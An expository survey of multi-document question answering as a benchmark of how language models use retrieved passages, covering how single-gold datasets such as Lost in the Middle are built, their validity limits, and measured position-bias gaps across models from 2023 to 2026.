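# Multi-document question answering as a test of how language models use retrieved evidence

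## What the test is and the terms it uses

Multi-document question answering is a test of how well a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, uses text that arrives together with a question. Each item pairs a question with several passages, usually from Wikipedia, and the model has to find the answer in the passages and write it out. The best-known version comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, who illustrated it with a query that somebody once typed into Google: "who got the first nobel prize in physics". The model first gets an instruction to answer only from the search results that follow, with a warning that some of them may be irrelevant. Then come five short extracts, each under the title of its Wikipedia article:

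- "Asian Americans in science and technology", a fragment about physics prizes that mentions Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar
- "List of Nobel laureates in Physics", with a sentence naming Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, of Germany, as the first winner, in 1901
- "Scientist", with a mention of Ramón y Cajal's prize of 1906
- "Norwegian Americans"
- "Maria Goeppert Mayer", the article on a much later physics laureate

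The question comes last. The right answer, Röntgen, appears only in the second extract. He won for the discovery of X-rays (Physics Today, *First Nobel Prizes*, 2015). To answer correctly, the model has to pass over several other prizewinners and connect "got" in the question with "was awarded" in the extract.

### Why test the reader alone

The test imitates the second half of a system that searches before it answers. In such a system, a *retriever* picks passages from a collection, and a *reader*, the language model, receives them and writes the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave this arrangement its name, *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and computed a vector for each, a list of numbers that stands for its content. Their retriever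 turned the question into a vector as well and returned the chunks whose vectors matched it best. A language model then generated the answer from the question and those chunks. Part of the attraction was that anyone can swap the collection for a newer one, whereas a model's own knowledge is hard to revise after training. Lewis and colleagues trained the retriever and the language model together, but many later systems just paste the retrieved passages into the model's input.

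If a system of this kind answers the Nobel question with "Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar", the retriever may have missed the passages about Röntgen, or it may have found one and the reader picked the wrong name. These two failures produce the same wrong answer but need different fixes. Some researchers classify such errors after they occur. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) divides the process into four steps (cutting documents into chunks, retrieving, reranking, and generating) and uses a language model to assign wrong answers to error types such as "Missed Retrieval", which means that the retrieved chunks lack the relevant information. *Optimizing Knowledge Integration in Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Self-Selection* (2025) separates "Lack of Evidence", where neither the passages nor the model's own knowledge is sufficient,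 from "Reasoning Error", where the model's explanation contains the information it needs but the final answer is wrong.

A little arithmetic shows why the overall score cannot do this sorting. Let $r$ be the share of questions for which the retriever finds a passage with the answer, $a_1$ the reader's accuracy on those questions, and $a_0$ its accuracy on the rest. Then

$$\text{system accuracy} = r\,a_1 + (1-r)\,a_0.$$

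The term $a_0$ is usually above zero, because a reader can sometimes answer without evidence. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the retriever or the reader is weak. For example, if $a_0 = 0.2$, a system with a weak retriever and a good reader ($r = 0.6$, $a_1 = 0.8$) scores 56%, and so does one with a good retriever and a weak reader ($r = 0.9$, $a_1 = 0.6$). Multi-document question answering fixes the passages in advance and makes sure that one of them holds the answer. This sets $r$ to 1, so the score measures only the reader.

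### The terms, on the Nobel item

The extract from "List of Nobel laureates in Physics" is the *gold document*, the passage labelled as containing the answer. In the data that accompany *Lost in the Middle*, each passage has one field for whether it is the gold passage and a separate field for whether it contains the text of an accepted answer.

The other four extracts are *distractors*, passages that are meant not to contain the answer. A *hard distractor* is on the question's topic, usually because a retriever found it, and a reader could mistake it for evidence. The extract about Chandrasekhar is one. A *random distractor* comes from the collection without regard to the question, such as a passage on bridge construction for the Nobel question. In a *single-gold setting*, exactly one passage in the input is meant to contain the answer, so an input of $k$ passages has $k-1$ distractors.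 The Nobel example has $k = 5$, and Liu and colleagues used 10, 20 and 30 in their experiments.

Scoring is mechanical. For each question $q_i$ there is a list $A_i$ of accepted answers and a set $D_i$ of passages, and the reader $f$ produces some text. Accuracy is the share of questions for which that text contains an accepted answer:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } a \in A_i \text{ occurs in } f(q_i, D_i)\big].$$

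The bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. For the Nobel question, the list has a single entry, "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", so a reader that answers "Wilhelm Röntgen" would get no credit, although that is correct. The score also doesn't depend on where the answer came from. A reader that found the name in the second extract and a reader that ignored all five extracts and remembered it both score 1.

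For that reason, experimenters usually report two more figures, computed with the same formula but a different $D_i$. *Closed-book accuracy* is the share of questions that the model answers correctly with no passages at all. It measures *parametric memory*, the knowledge stored in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) rather than given in its input. *FusionFactory* (2025) uses the Nobel question in this form, as an example of a world-knowledge question that language models answer from memory. *Oracle accuracy* is the share of questions that the model answers correctly when it gets only the gold document. For the Nobel question, the input would be only the question and the extract from the list of laureates.

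Closed-book and oracle accuracy give a scale for the single-gold score. The first estimates how well the model would do from memory alone, and the second measures how well it does when it doesn't have to find the right passage. The score with distractors will probably fall between them, although the definitions don't guarantee it.

### Where the task comes from

The oldest part of the test is reading comprehension, in which a system gets one passage and answers questions about it. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) made this a large-scale test for machine learning. Paid crowdworkers wrote more than 100,000 questions while looking at paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the answer to each question was a stretch of text in its paragraph. The system was always given the right paragraph.

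Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, thought this unrealistic for a system that has to answer questions on any subject. They kept the SQuAD questions, took away the paragraphs, and made their system search more than five million Wikipedia articles. The TREC evaluations of search systems had set questions to be answered from a large collection as early as 1999, and Chen and colleagues combined that older task with the new neural models for reading comprehension. Their program had a "Document Retriever", which returned five articles, and a "Document Reader", which marked the answer in them. The terms "retriever" and "reader" follow this division. Restricting the system to Wikipedia also made the task stricter than a search of the whole web, because the system could not rely on a fact appearing more than once.

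A test that gives the system a fixed set of passages, including distractors, falls between these two tasks. *HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains questions that require facts from two paragraphs (*multi-hop questions*) and has two settings. In one, the system searches Wikipedia itself. In the other, it receives ten paragraphs, two that the question was written from and eight distractors that a retriever found. Every system receives the same ten, so a difference between two systems' scores cannot come from better search.

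Liu and colleagues kept the fixed set, reduced the gold documents to one, and varied its position in the input. They did this because the amount of text a leading model could accept had grown within about three years from some 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) to as many as 100,000, and nobody knew how much of it the models used. Their work circulated in 2023, and the journal version appeared in February 2024. The test with one long document is still used. *Just read twice* (2024) asks the same Nobel question about the opening part of the Wikipedia page that lists the physics laureates, with that text printed twice in a row.

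### Three questions about validity

*Validity* is the degree to which a test score supports the conclusion drawn from it. An accuracy figure describes how one reader did on one set of items, but people who cite it generally want to conclude something broader, such as that a model uses retrieved evidence well or would do well in a search product. The idea comes from educational and psychological testing, where the 2014 professional standards, as quoted by NISS (2015), tie validity to the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. A test can therefore be valid for one use and not for another. A single-gold score may be good evidence that a reader can pick a name out of a pile of extracts but poor evidence of how often a search engine built on that reader will be right.

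Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the structure of such a conclusion as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I.$$

Here $M(F)$ is the measured score of a set of models $F$, $I$ is the inference someone wants to draw from it, and $A$ is whatever else must be true for that inference to hold. Most disputes about a benchmark are about $A$. The measurement theorist Michael Kane compared the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge, because one failed step can bring down the conclusion even if the others hold. The argument from multi-document question answering has three steps, and each can fail independently of the others.

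When a fact is as well known as the winner of the first Nobel Prize in Physics, a right answer is weak evidence that the model used the passage. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, recommend that when a test requires world knowledge but is not meant to measure it, the tester should first measure that knowledge directly and then adjust the scores. The obvious measure is closed-book accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly without passages. Adjusting the scores is harder, because a model that could have answered from memory may still have taken the answer from the passage, and the output is the same either way. The informative items are those that the model gets wrong without passages and right with them. Even some of these may be lucky guesses, since a model that has never heard of Röntgen could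 pick from the handful of scientists' names in the five extracts and sometimes be right.

Whether a change in score can be attributed to the cause the experimenter names depends mainly on the design of the comparison. *Information overload*, a blog post by Liu, Paranjape and colleagues on the same experiments, prints a three-passage version of the Nobel item twice, once with the Röntgen passage second and once with it first. Only the order differs, so if accuracy changes over many such pairs, order is the natural explanation. Experimenters summarise such a change as the *position gap*, the difference in accuracy between the best and the worst position of the gold document. Other manipulations are harder to interpret. Going from five passages to twenty makes the input longer but also adds more physicists who could be mistaken for the answer, and either could cause a drop in accuracy. Faulty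 labels can also mislead. A passage that calls the winner "Wilhelm Röntgen" does not contain the accepted string, so a filter that looks for the string could let it in as a distractor. The reader could then find the answer in two passages when the experimenter believed it was in only one.

In the single-gold setting, exactly one passage contains the answer, but Liu and colleagues point out that among the top results of a real search, none or many may contain it. *TSPO* (2026), which concerns language models that run their own searches, includes an example with a close variant of the Nobel question. The search returns three passages, and two of them, from the articles "Nobel Prize in Physics" and "Wilhelm Röntgen", name Röntgen as the first winner. This is easier for the model than the single-gold setting, since it can miss one of these passages and still find the answer in the other. When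 a search returns nothing useful, the model should notice that the evidence is missing, and a test in which the answer is always present doesn't measure this.

Freiesleben and Zezulka call the step from one benchmark to others an extrapolation. In their case study of ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, models' error rates did not carry over reliably to other image collections, but the ranking of the models largely did. The same could be true of readers. A single-gold score might poorly predict how often a complete system answers correctly but still reliably indicate which of two readers to use in it. It could also fail at both, if the readers that are best at ignoring distractors are not the best at combining several good passages or at reporting that there are none.

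## How a single-gold dataset is built

The conclusions a single-gold score can support depend heavily on how the dataset was built. Most later work either reuses Liu and colleagues' data or follows their procedure with a step or two changed.

### From a search query to a prompt

The questions come from NaturalQuestions-Open, a collection of queries that people typed into Google. Human annotators looked for the answer to each query in Wikipedia and marked it at two lengths. The long answer is the paragraph, list or table that contains the information, and the short answer is the name, date or phrase itself. Liu and colleagues kept the 2,655 queries whose long answer is a paragraph and used that paragraph as the gold document, so they did not need a retriever to find it.

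Liu and colleagues found the distractors by searching a late-2018 copy of Wikipedia, divided into chunks of at most 100 tokens, with a retriever called Contriever. Contriever compares vectors, as the retriever of Lewis and colleagues does, and had extra training on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with matching passages. For an input of $k$ passages, they took the $k-1$ highest-ranked chunks that did not contain the text of any annotated short answer, using string comparison to check.

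This filter can remove the passages most relevant to the question from the pool of distractors. For the Nobel question, a passage from Röntgen's biography would rank near the top, but the filter would probably remove it because it would very likely contain "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". The remaining passages are about other laureates or scientists in general. When Wikipedia repeats an answer in many places, the filter discards many passages and the distractors come from further down the ranking. Two questions with 19 distractors each can therefore differ a lot in how likely those distractors are to mislead a model. The released data keep each passage's original rank, so anyone could measure this.

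The next step is the order. Liu and colleagues left the distractors in falling order of relevance and inserted the gold document at a chosen index $p$, counting from 0. With $g$ for the gold document and $d_1, d_2, \dots$ for the distractors from most to least relevant, the input is

$$D(p) = (d_1, \dots, d_p,\; g,\; d_{p+1}, \dots, d_{k-1}).$$

When $p$ changes, the distractors keep their relative order, and some shift by one place. Inputs of 10 passages had the gold document at index 0, 4 or 9. Inputs of 20 added indices 14 and 19, and inputs of 30 added 24 and 29. That makes 15 versions of every question, or 39,825 prompts for a model that can accept all three input lengths. Running all the paper's experiments on GPT-4 would have cost more than $6,000, so Liu and colleagues tested that model on 500 random questions with 20 passages each.

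For the same question, a longer input contains all the passages in a shorter one, plus the next distractors in the ranking. A 20-passage input, for example, has the nine distractors from the 10-passage input and the ten ranked after them. Adding passages therefore lengthens the input and lowers the average relevance of the distractors.

The prompt has the layout of the Nobel example and includes the instruction to answer "using only the provided search results". The phrase "search results" could suggest that the best passage is at the top, so Liu and colleagues also ran a version with shuffled distractors and a statement that the order was random. The overall trends were the same. The model generates its answer by greedy decoding, always picking the most probable next token, so random word choice can't make the answers differ. The last step is the string match against the annotated short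 answers.

Other researchers soon adopted the same setup. *Found in the Middle* (Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) used it to study where a model's attention goes. The only change was to put the question both before and after the passages.

### Why one gold document

The main reason to use a single gold passage is that the experimenter can reorder the passages, or add passages without the answer, without changing the right answer, as Liu and colleagues point out about their design. For example, Röntgen is the answer to "Who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics?" whether his passage comes first or last, and adding 15 passages about other physicists doesn't change that.

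A stricter version of the same idea appears in work on questions about photographs. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost at the End*, built three prompts for each question, with the gold document first, in the middle or last, and kept everything else identical down to the order of the distractors. Any difference in accuracy between the three must then come from position. The comparison also runs within each question. If $s_i(p)$ is 1 when the reader answers question $i$ correctly with the gold document at index $p$, and 0 otherwise, the difference between two positions is

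$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[s_i(p) - s_i(q)\big] = \frac{b-c}{N},$$

where $b$ is the number of questions that the reader gets right only at $p$ and $c$ the number that it gets right only at $q$. All other questions cancel. That includes the questions the reader can answer from memory at either position and those that are too hard for it at both.

Pairing also makes comparisons on a small dataset more precise. Suppose a reader scores 45% at one position and 29% at another on the same 500 questions, with $b = 90$ questions answered correctly only at the first position and $c = 10$ only at the second. The 16-point difference has a standard error of about 1.9 points. With separate samples of 500 questions for each position, the standard error would be about 3 points. Liu, Gu and colleagues use around 500 questions per benchmark and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions,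 which preserves the pairing. For a control experiment without images, they used 500 of the original 2,655 queries.

A set of 20 passages has 20 possible positions for one gold document, but 190 possible pairs of positions for two. With two, the answer's position can no longer be given as one number, and the two passages could disagree. An experimenter can handle these problems, but needs many more prompts, and the results are harder to interpret.

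Another reason to build the dataset this way is that it needs no new human labelling. The annotators of NaturalQuestions had already marked a paragraph for each query, and the string filter runs automatically. Labelling every passage that contains an answer would mean reading about 50,000 distractors for the 20-passage inputs alone. Writing new questions also takes a long time. Six researchers worked for eight months to produce the 254 questions in *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions that tend to produce conflicting or unhelpful search results. Each question took more than an hour on average.

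The third advantage is a clear ceiling. When one passage holds the answer, there is only one possible oracle input, which is that passage alone. Oracle accuracy for the six models Liu and colleagues tested ranged from 76.1% (Claude-1.3) to 88.6% (the long-input version of GPT-3.5-Turbo). The models therefore failed on 11 to 24% of the questions with nothing to search through, perhaps because they misread the passage or phrased a correct answer differently from the annotators. Without the oracle figure, someone might blame the distractors for those errors. The oracle figure also matters when comparing models. Claude-1.3 scores below the open model LongChat-13B on some inputs with distractors, for example with the gold document first among 10 passages. This is weak evidence that Claude is worse at finding the passage, because LongChat-13B also has higher oracle accuracy (83.4%). On the photograph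 questions of Liu, Gu and colleagues, the ceiling was lower still, between 50% and 72% depending on the reader and the benchmark.

### What the choice costs

A question is suitable only if a single paragraph can answer it, so the first step removed queries whose long answer was a list or a table. "Who got the first nobel prize in physics" stays in the dataset, but "which physicists won the prize for work on X-rays" has several right answers (Röntgen, von Laue, the Braggs and others) and would need a list or several passages. Disputed questions are also a problem, because a distractor may support a different answer that is just as good.

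Later dataset builders screen out questions with more than one defensible answer. Pham and colleagues told their question writers to prefer "on what date" to "when", so that only one answer would fit. Ahmad, Adiba and colleagues (2025), in *bnContextQA*, a dataset in Bangla, kept only questions with short, unambiguous answers. For the test data in *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged whether any answer labeled "distractor" was in fact a defensible answer to the question. This filter removed 9%, 15% and 23% of the items from three different sources. The questions that remain after screening are mostly fact lookup, so a high single-gold score is mainly evidence about fact lookup.

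The assumption that only one passage holds the fact can also be false. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark of long visual documents and found that for 47 of 196 questions (24%), the 15-page input included a page that supports the same fact as the gold page but isn't labeled gold.

A second drawback is that every item has an answer, so refusing is never the right response. A reader whose best guess is right one time in ten scores 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by declining. The scoring therefore always favours guessing, which is the opposite of what most people want from a search product. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that places long documents among distractors, uses a prompt that tells the model to reply "Not answerable" if the documents do not contain the answer. But every question has a source document that does contain it, and the grader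 marks refusals as wrong, so the extra option can only lower the score of a model that follows the instruction.

Avoiding this drawback means leaving the single-gold setting. *NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) pairs each question with sets of news articles that sometimes lack a necessary fact, and includes "unanswerable" among seven answer options. "Unanswerable" is the correct choice for 4,802 of the 5,959 items in its main test. *MemoReason* (2026) also contains questions about information that the document does not provide.

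The last cost is less obvious. The gold document comes from the annotators and the distractors come from a search of chunked Wikipedia, so the two kinds of passage may not look alike. The token counts that Liu and colleagues published allow a rough check. These are the averages for GPT-3.5-Turbo:

| Input | Average tokens | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Question only (closed-book) | 15.3 | 2.2 |
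| Gold document only (oracle) | 156.0 | 41.8 |
| 10 passages | 1,475.6 | 86.5 |
| 20 passages | 2,946.2 | 155.1 |
| 30 passages | 4,419.2 | 226.5 |

Going from 10 passages to 20 adds 1,470.6 tokens, or about 147 per distractor with its number and title. This exceeds the stated limit of 100 tokens, probably because the limit is measured in something closer to words. The oracle input is 140.7 tokens longer than the closed-book input because it adds the instruction and the gold document. The instruction takes roughly 25 tokens, which leaves about 115 for the gold document. The gold document therefore seems to be about a fifth shorter than a distractor on average.

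The gold document also varies more in length than the distractors. The oracle input's length has a standard deviation of 41.8 tokens, nearly all of which must come from the gold document. If the distractors varied as much, independently of each other, inputs of 10 passages would have a standard deviation of about 132 tokens, but the actual figure is 86.5. The longest oracle input has 449 tokens, so its gold document must be nearly three times as long as a typical distractor. The released data include a copy of each gold paragraph cut at random to about 100 words, presumably to bring it closer to the length of the distractors.

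A gold document that looks different from the distractors probably has little effect on the position gap, because the same gold document appears in every slot. It could affect the absolute score more, since a passage that stands out is easier to pick for reasons unrelated to reading. An easy check is to give the reader the passages without the question, ask which one looks different, and see whether it picks the gold document more often than chance.

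The version of Wikipedia the annotators used and the searched copy also differ slightly in date, so a chunk may hold an answer that was right at another time.

### What later datasets changed

Datasets from 2025 and 2026 keep the basic arrangement of one question and many passages, but change nearly every step. *LC-Eval* (Jubair, Omayrah and colleagues, 2025) departs furthest from the original. The dataset is in Arabic and English, and GPT-4o wrote each question from a main document and one to three similar ones, so the answer needs several documents and there is no longer a single gold document. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a third kind of distractor besides hard and random ones, in which a small language model writes short, authoritative-looking passages with a false answer.

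| Design choice | In *Lost in the Middle* | Later alternative | Dataset that made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of distractor | Retrieved chunks | Hard and random distractors of similar length, in separate conditions | MUDDLE, Luo and colleagues |
| Kind of distractor | Retrieved chunks | Machine-written passages with a false answer | *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* |
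| Check that distractors lack the answer | String match | Language-model filter | LongSeal, the long-input part of SealQA, Pham and colleagues |
| Check that distractors lack the answer | String match | Native speakers pick passages by hand | bnContextQA, Ahmad and colleagues |
| Place of the gold document | Each of several fixed indices | One random place | LongSeal, Pham and colleagues |
| Facts | Real | Invented news events | NeoQA, Glockner and colleagues |
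| Origin of the questions | Google queries | GPT-4o writes, three people check | LC-Eval, Jubair and colleagues |
| Scoring | Accepted answer occurs in the output | A language model judges the meaning | MUDDLE, Luo and colleagues |

The hard and random distractors in MUDDLE are meant to separate the effect of topic from that of length. Luo and colleagues started from 270 questions that people had written about 85 long PDF documents. They searched for four hard distractors per source document and kept only distractors of 10 to 40 pages. The random distractors for a question are the hard distractors of other questions, so both kinds come from the same pool with the same range of lengths, and a difference in accuracy between them should reflect topic. The match is imperfect, since with two distractors the hard inputs have about 11% more characters than the random ones at the median. The gold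 documents are not matched for length and run from 9 to 198 pages, so the old problem of a gold document that looks different from the distractors is, if anything, worse here.

Researchers use language-model filters because string matching misses paraphrases and shorter forms of a name. Pham and colleagues collected up to 50 web pages per question through Google, including some from before 2023 to bring in outdated information. GPT-4o mini then removed any page from which a reader might infer the answer, a much stricter test than checking for the answer string. Luo and colleagues first had Claude Haiku 4.5 try to answer the question from a candidate document's title and abstract, and discarded the document if the answer matched the reference. A string check and a human review followed, and the review flagged 42 of 274 items for repair. The model would miss an answer on page 20 of a report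 because it sees only the title and abstract, and the string check skips short words and small numbers.

Choosing distractors by hand gives the tightest control over them. Ahmad and colleagues had native speakers of Bangla choose 29 distractors for each of 350 questions. Each distractor had to be on the same broad topic as the gold document, share vocabulary with it, match it in length and complexity, and contain neither the answer nor a paraphrase of the answer. Matching length and complexity addresses the mismatch that the token counts suggest in the original data. The drawback is scale, since the original data has 2,655 questions.

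Ahmad and colleagues followed the original and moved each gold document through a list of fixed positions. LongSeal puts the gold document at a random position among 12, 20 or 30 distractors. This works for measuring overall accuracy, and it keeps a model from benefiting from a position it favours. It is poor for measuring the effect of position, because each position is tested on different questions, and 254 questions spread over 31 positions leave about eight for each. MUDDLE also chooses the position at random, but reproducibly, so it is the same for every model. The random number depends on an identifier for the combination of question and condition, so the gold document may sit in different positions in the hard and random versions of the same question. That would add some noise to the comparison the benchmark exists to make.

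Machine-written questions are easy to produce, and the builder knows which document each one came from, but they need heavy screening. Glockner and colleagues, who generated all their articles and questions with GPT-4o, discarded 1,122 questions (42.5%) because GPT-4o could not answer them from the sentences it had based them on. Jubair and colleagues had GPT-4o grade its own questions before three human annotators reviewed them, and kept a question if two of the three accepted it. For questions on several documents, the annotators read summaries of the relevant texts, so they could confirm that the answer followed from the summaries but not that the other documents in the input lacked it.

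A model may also already know the material it writes about. GPT-4o averaged 75.88 on LC-Eval with the documents and 56.41 without them, and Jubair and colleagues acknowledge that their data may favour it over other models. Using invented facts avoids this problem, but it means that the articles are not written by people.

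## Experiments that move the gold document

Moving the gold document while everything else stays the same is the oldest experiment on this data. A reader that uses its whole input well should score about the same wherever the answer sits. The models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2023 did not. These are their accuracies with 20 passages, in per cent, for the five positions tested:

| Model | Index 0 (first) | Index 4 | Index 9 | Index 14 | Index 19 (last) | Best minus worst |
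|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 16.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 4.5 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 4.2 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell 22 percentage points when the gold document moved from first place to tenth, and recovered about nine of those points when it moved to last. The plot of accuracy against position is a lopsided U. The model did worse with the gold document in the middle of the input than with no passages, when it scored 56.1%.

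The last column is the position gap. If $A(p)$ is the accuracy with the gold document at index $p$, and $P$ is the set of positions tested, then

$$G = \max_{p \in P} A(p) - \min_{p \in P} A(p).$$

This number does not show the shape of the curve. LongChat's gap is large, but its accuracy is no better with the gold document in the last position (55.0%) than in the middle (55.3%), so its curve drops and then levels off. *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) instead uses two numbers: primacy, which is accuracy at the start minus accuracy in the middle, and recency, which is accuracy at the end minus accuracy in the middle. With index 9 as the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo has a primacy of 22.0 points and a recency of 9.4, while LongChat has 13.3 and −0.3.

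The gap between a model's best and worst positions also doesn't measure its overall accuracy. Claude-1.3's accuracy varied by only about 4 points across the five positions, but it averaged 58%, against 61% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Someone who could always put the best passage first would have done much better with GPT-3.5-Turbo, but with no control over the order they might prefer Claude-1.3, which was more accurate at its worst position (55.9% against 53.8%).

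Longer inputs made the gap between the best and worst positions somewhat larger. It was 15.6 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo with 10 passages and 22.9 points for the long-input version with 30. Part of the increase may come from testing more positions, which can widen the gap but not narrow it. Liu and colleagues tested three positions with 10 passages and seven with 30. GPT-4, tested on 500 questions, scored higher than every other model but still had a U-shaped curve.

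### Simpler explanations for the drop

Models' tendency to treat search results as ranked probably explains only a small part of the first position's advantage. When the distractors were shuffled, accuracy still followed a U-shaped curve across gold document positions, though it fell slightly at the very start and rose slightly in the middle and at the end.

Another possible cause was the position of the question. In these models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so when the question comes last, the model processes all 20 passages without knowing what to look for. Liu and colleagues put the question both before and after the passages, which should have fixed this, but accuracy rose slightly when the gold document came first and fell slightly when it was anywhere else.

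To test whether the difficulty came from understanding language, "Lost in the Middle" replaced the passages with a list of random pairs. Each pair consists of two 128-bit identifiers, a key and a value, and the model has to return the value for a given key. The task requires no knowledge or paraphrase, and there are no plausible wrong answers. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect with 75, 140 and 300 pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct again did worst when the requested pair was in the middle of the list, and with 300 pairs the long-input GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% in its worst position. Repeating the question did help here, and the same model scored 100% when the key was stated both before and after the list.

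Models probably fail at the two tasks for partly different reasons. A model can easily find an exact string if it is given the string in advance, but it has trouble choosing among 20 passages on related topics even when it is given the question in advance.

Training the model to follow instructions doesn't seem to cause the U-shaped curve either. MPT-30B had the curve before and after this training, though the accuracy gap between its best and worst positions shrank from nearly 10 points to around 4. Model size mattered more. Among the Llama-2 models, the 7B version (7 billion parameters) did better only when the gold document was near the end of the input, while the 13B and 70B versions had the U-shaped curve.

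Later work suggests that the prompt matters more than the 2023 controls indicated. Behera and colleagues moved the gold document through all ten positions of a 10-passage input. On 200 questions, changing the prompt template reduced the primacy of a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) from 7.0 points to 0.5. They also tested Mamba, a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at earlier tokens. Repeating the question before the passages raised Mamba's primacy from 0 to 10.3 points. These are exploratory results on small models, and Behera and colleagues have reserved 1,855 of the original questions for later confirmation. Still, a position curve seems to depend on the prompt as well as the model, so comparing two models with only one prompt could be misleading.

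### The gap in models from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent study, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026), tested eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. It used 20 passages, the same five positions as in 2023, and 500 questions in each of four languages. In English the gap was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 3.5 for Qwen3-8B, and from 2.1 (GPT-5.2) to 2.8 for all the larger models. Gaps in other languages were often wider. Qwen3-1.7B had a gap of 9.8 points in Spanish, and DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 6.2 in Arabic, though GPT-5.2's gap in Arabic was 1.2. Most models still did slightly better at the two ends than in the middle.

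A gap of 2 points may be no gap at all. The best of five noisy scores always exceeds the worst, so $G$ is above zero even for a reader that doesn't care about order. Suppose position has no effect, but on a share $\delta$ of the questions the reader is right at one position and wrong at another for incidental reasons. With $N$ questions and five positions, the expected gap is then roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[G] \approx 2.33\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2N}},$$

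where 2.33 is the average distance between the largest and smallest of five draws from a standard normal distribution. With $N = 500$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this gives 2.3 points. The English gaps of the larger models are therefore about what chance would produce if one answer in ten flipped. With the 2,655 questions of 2023, the same formula gives 1.0 point, so even Claude-1.3's gap of 4.2 was probably real.

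Li and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 with extended reasoning, in which a model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. This flattened the curves further. Without extended reasoning, the two models' gaps were only 2.1 and 2.7 points in English, so there was less room for them to shrink than in Arabic, where both gaps exceeded 6 points.

However, this test was easier than the one from 2023. Li and colleagues chose the 19 distractors at random from the same question-answering dataset, MLQA, while Liu and colleagues used the passages that a retriever ranked highest. If the question is about the first Nobel Prize in Physics and the other 19 passages are about unrelated subjects, a model can find the right passage by its topic. This makes it hard to say how much of the improvement since GPT-3.5-Turbo comes from better models. Some of it surely does, because the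 2023 models had trouble when the gold document was in the middle, even when Liu and colleagues gave them random distractors.

Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without, and classified what had gone wrong without it. They attributed 25 of the 65 (38.4%) to a failure to reconcile conflicting documents. This is odd, because an input with one relevant passage and 19 random ones should contain nothing to reconcile. Either some of the random passages did bear on the question, in which case the inputs were not really single-gold, or the category is broader than its name suggests. A list of the 25 questions with their passages would show which.

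The position of the evidence still affects newer models on harder tasks. *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026) tests models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one setting, the model cannot search and has to combine evidence from a fixed pool of documents that includes distractors. Most models were sensitive to whether the evidence came first, in the middle or last, and their results were less stable when it did not come first. Letting a model try three times helped but did not remove the problem. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with long documents, reports scores by position for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and no position is best for all of them.

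### Readers that favour only the start

In *Lost at the End*, a June 2026 paper on questions about photographs, Liu, Gu and colleagues found a strong advantage for the first position and usually none for the last, rather than a U-shaped pattern. With 10 passages on the INFOSEEK benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 45.2% with the gold document first, 32.3% with it in the middle and 28.6% with it last. Across three models and two benchmarks, the first position beat the last by 16 to 26 points, and the last position did somewhat better than the middle in only one of the six combinations. On INFOSEEK, the gap between first and last was 10.5 points for the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B, compared with 16.5 for the 7B model, mainly because the larger model did better in the later positions.

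The images did not cause this position effect. When Liu, Gu and colleagues removed the image and kept the rest of the prompt identical, the first position's advantage over the last grew from 16.5 to 22.6 points in the same test, and it did not shrink in either of the other two combinations they checked. The size of the advantage does depend on the dataset. On a sample of the original Google queries, without images, it was only 5.2 to 7.4 points for the same three models.

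The distractors in this work were in order of rank, so when the gold document was elsewhere, the first slot usually held the wrong passage that looked most relevant. Models might therefore have copied wrong answers from the first slot because of its position or because the passage there resembled the question. To separate these explanations, Liu, Gu and colleagues kept the gold document last and reversed the order of the distractors. Position mattered far more than similarity. Qwen2.5-VL-7B took a wrong answer 73 times from the least relevant distractor, now first, and 7 times from the most relevant one, now ninth.

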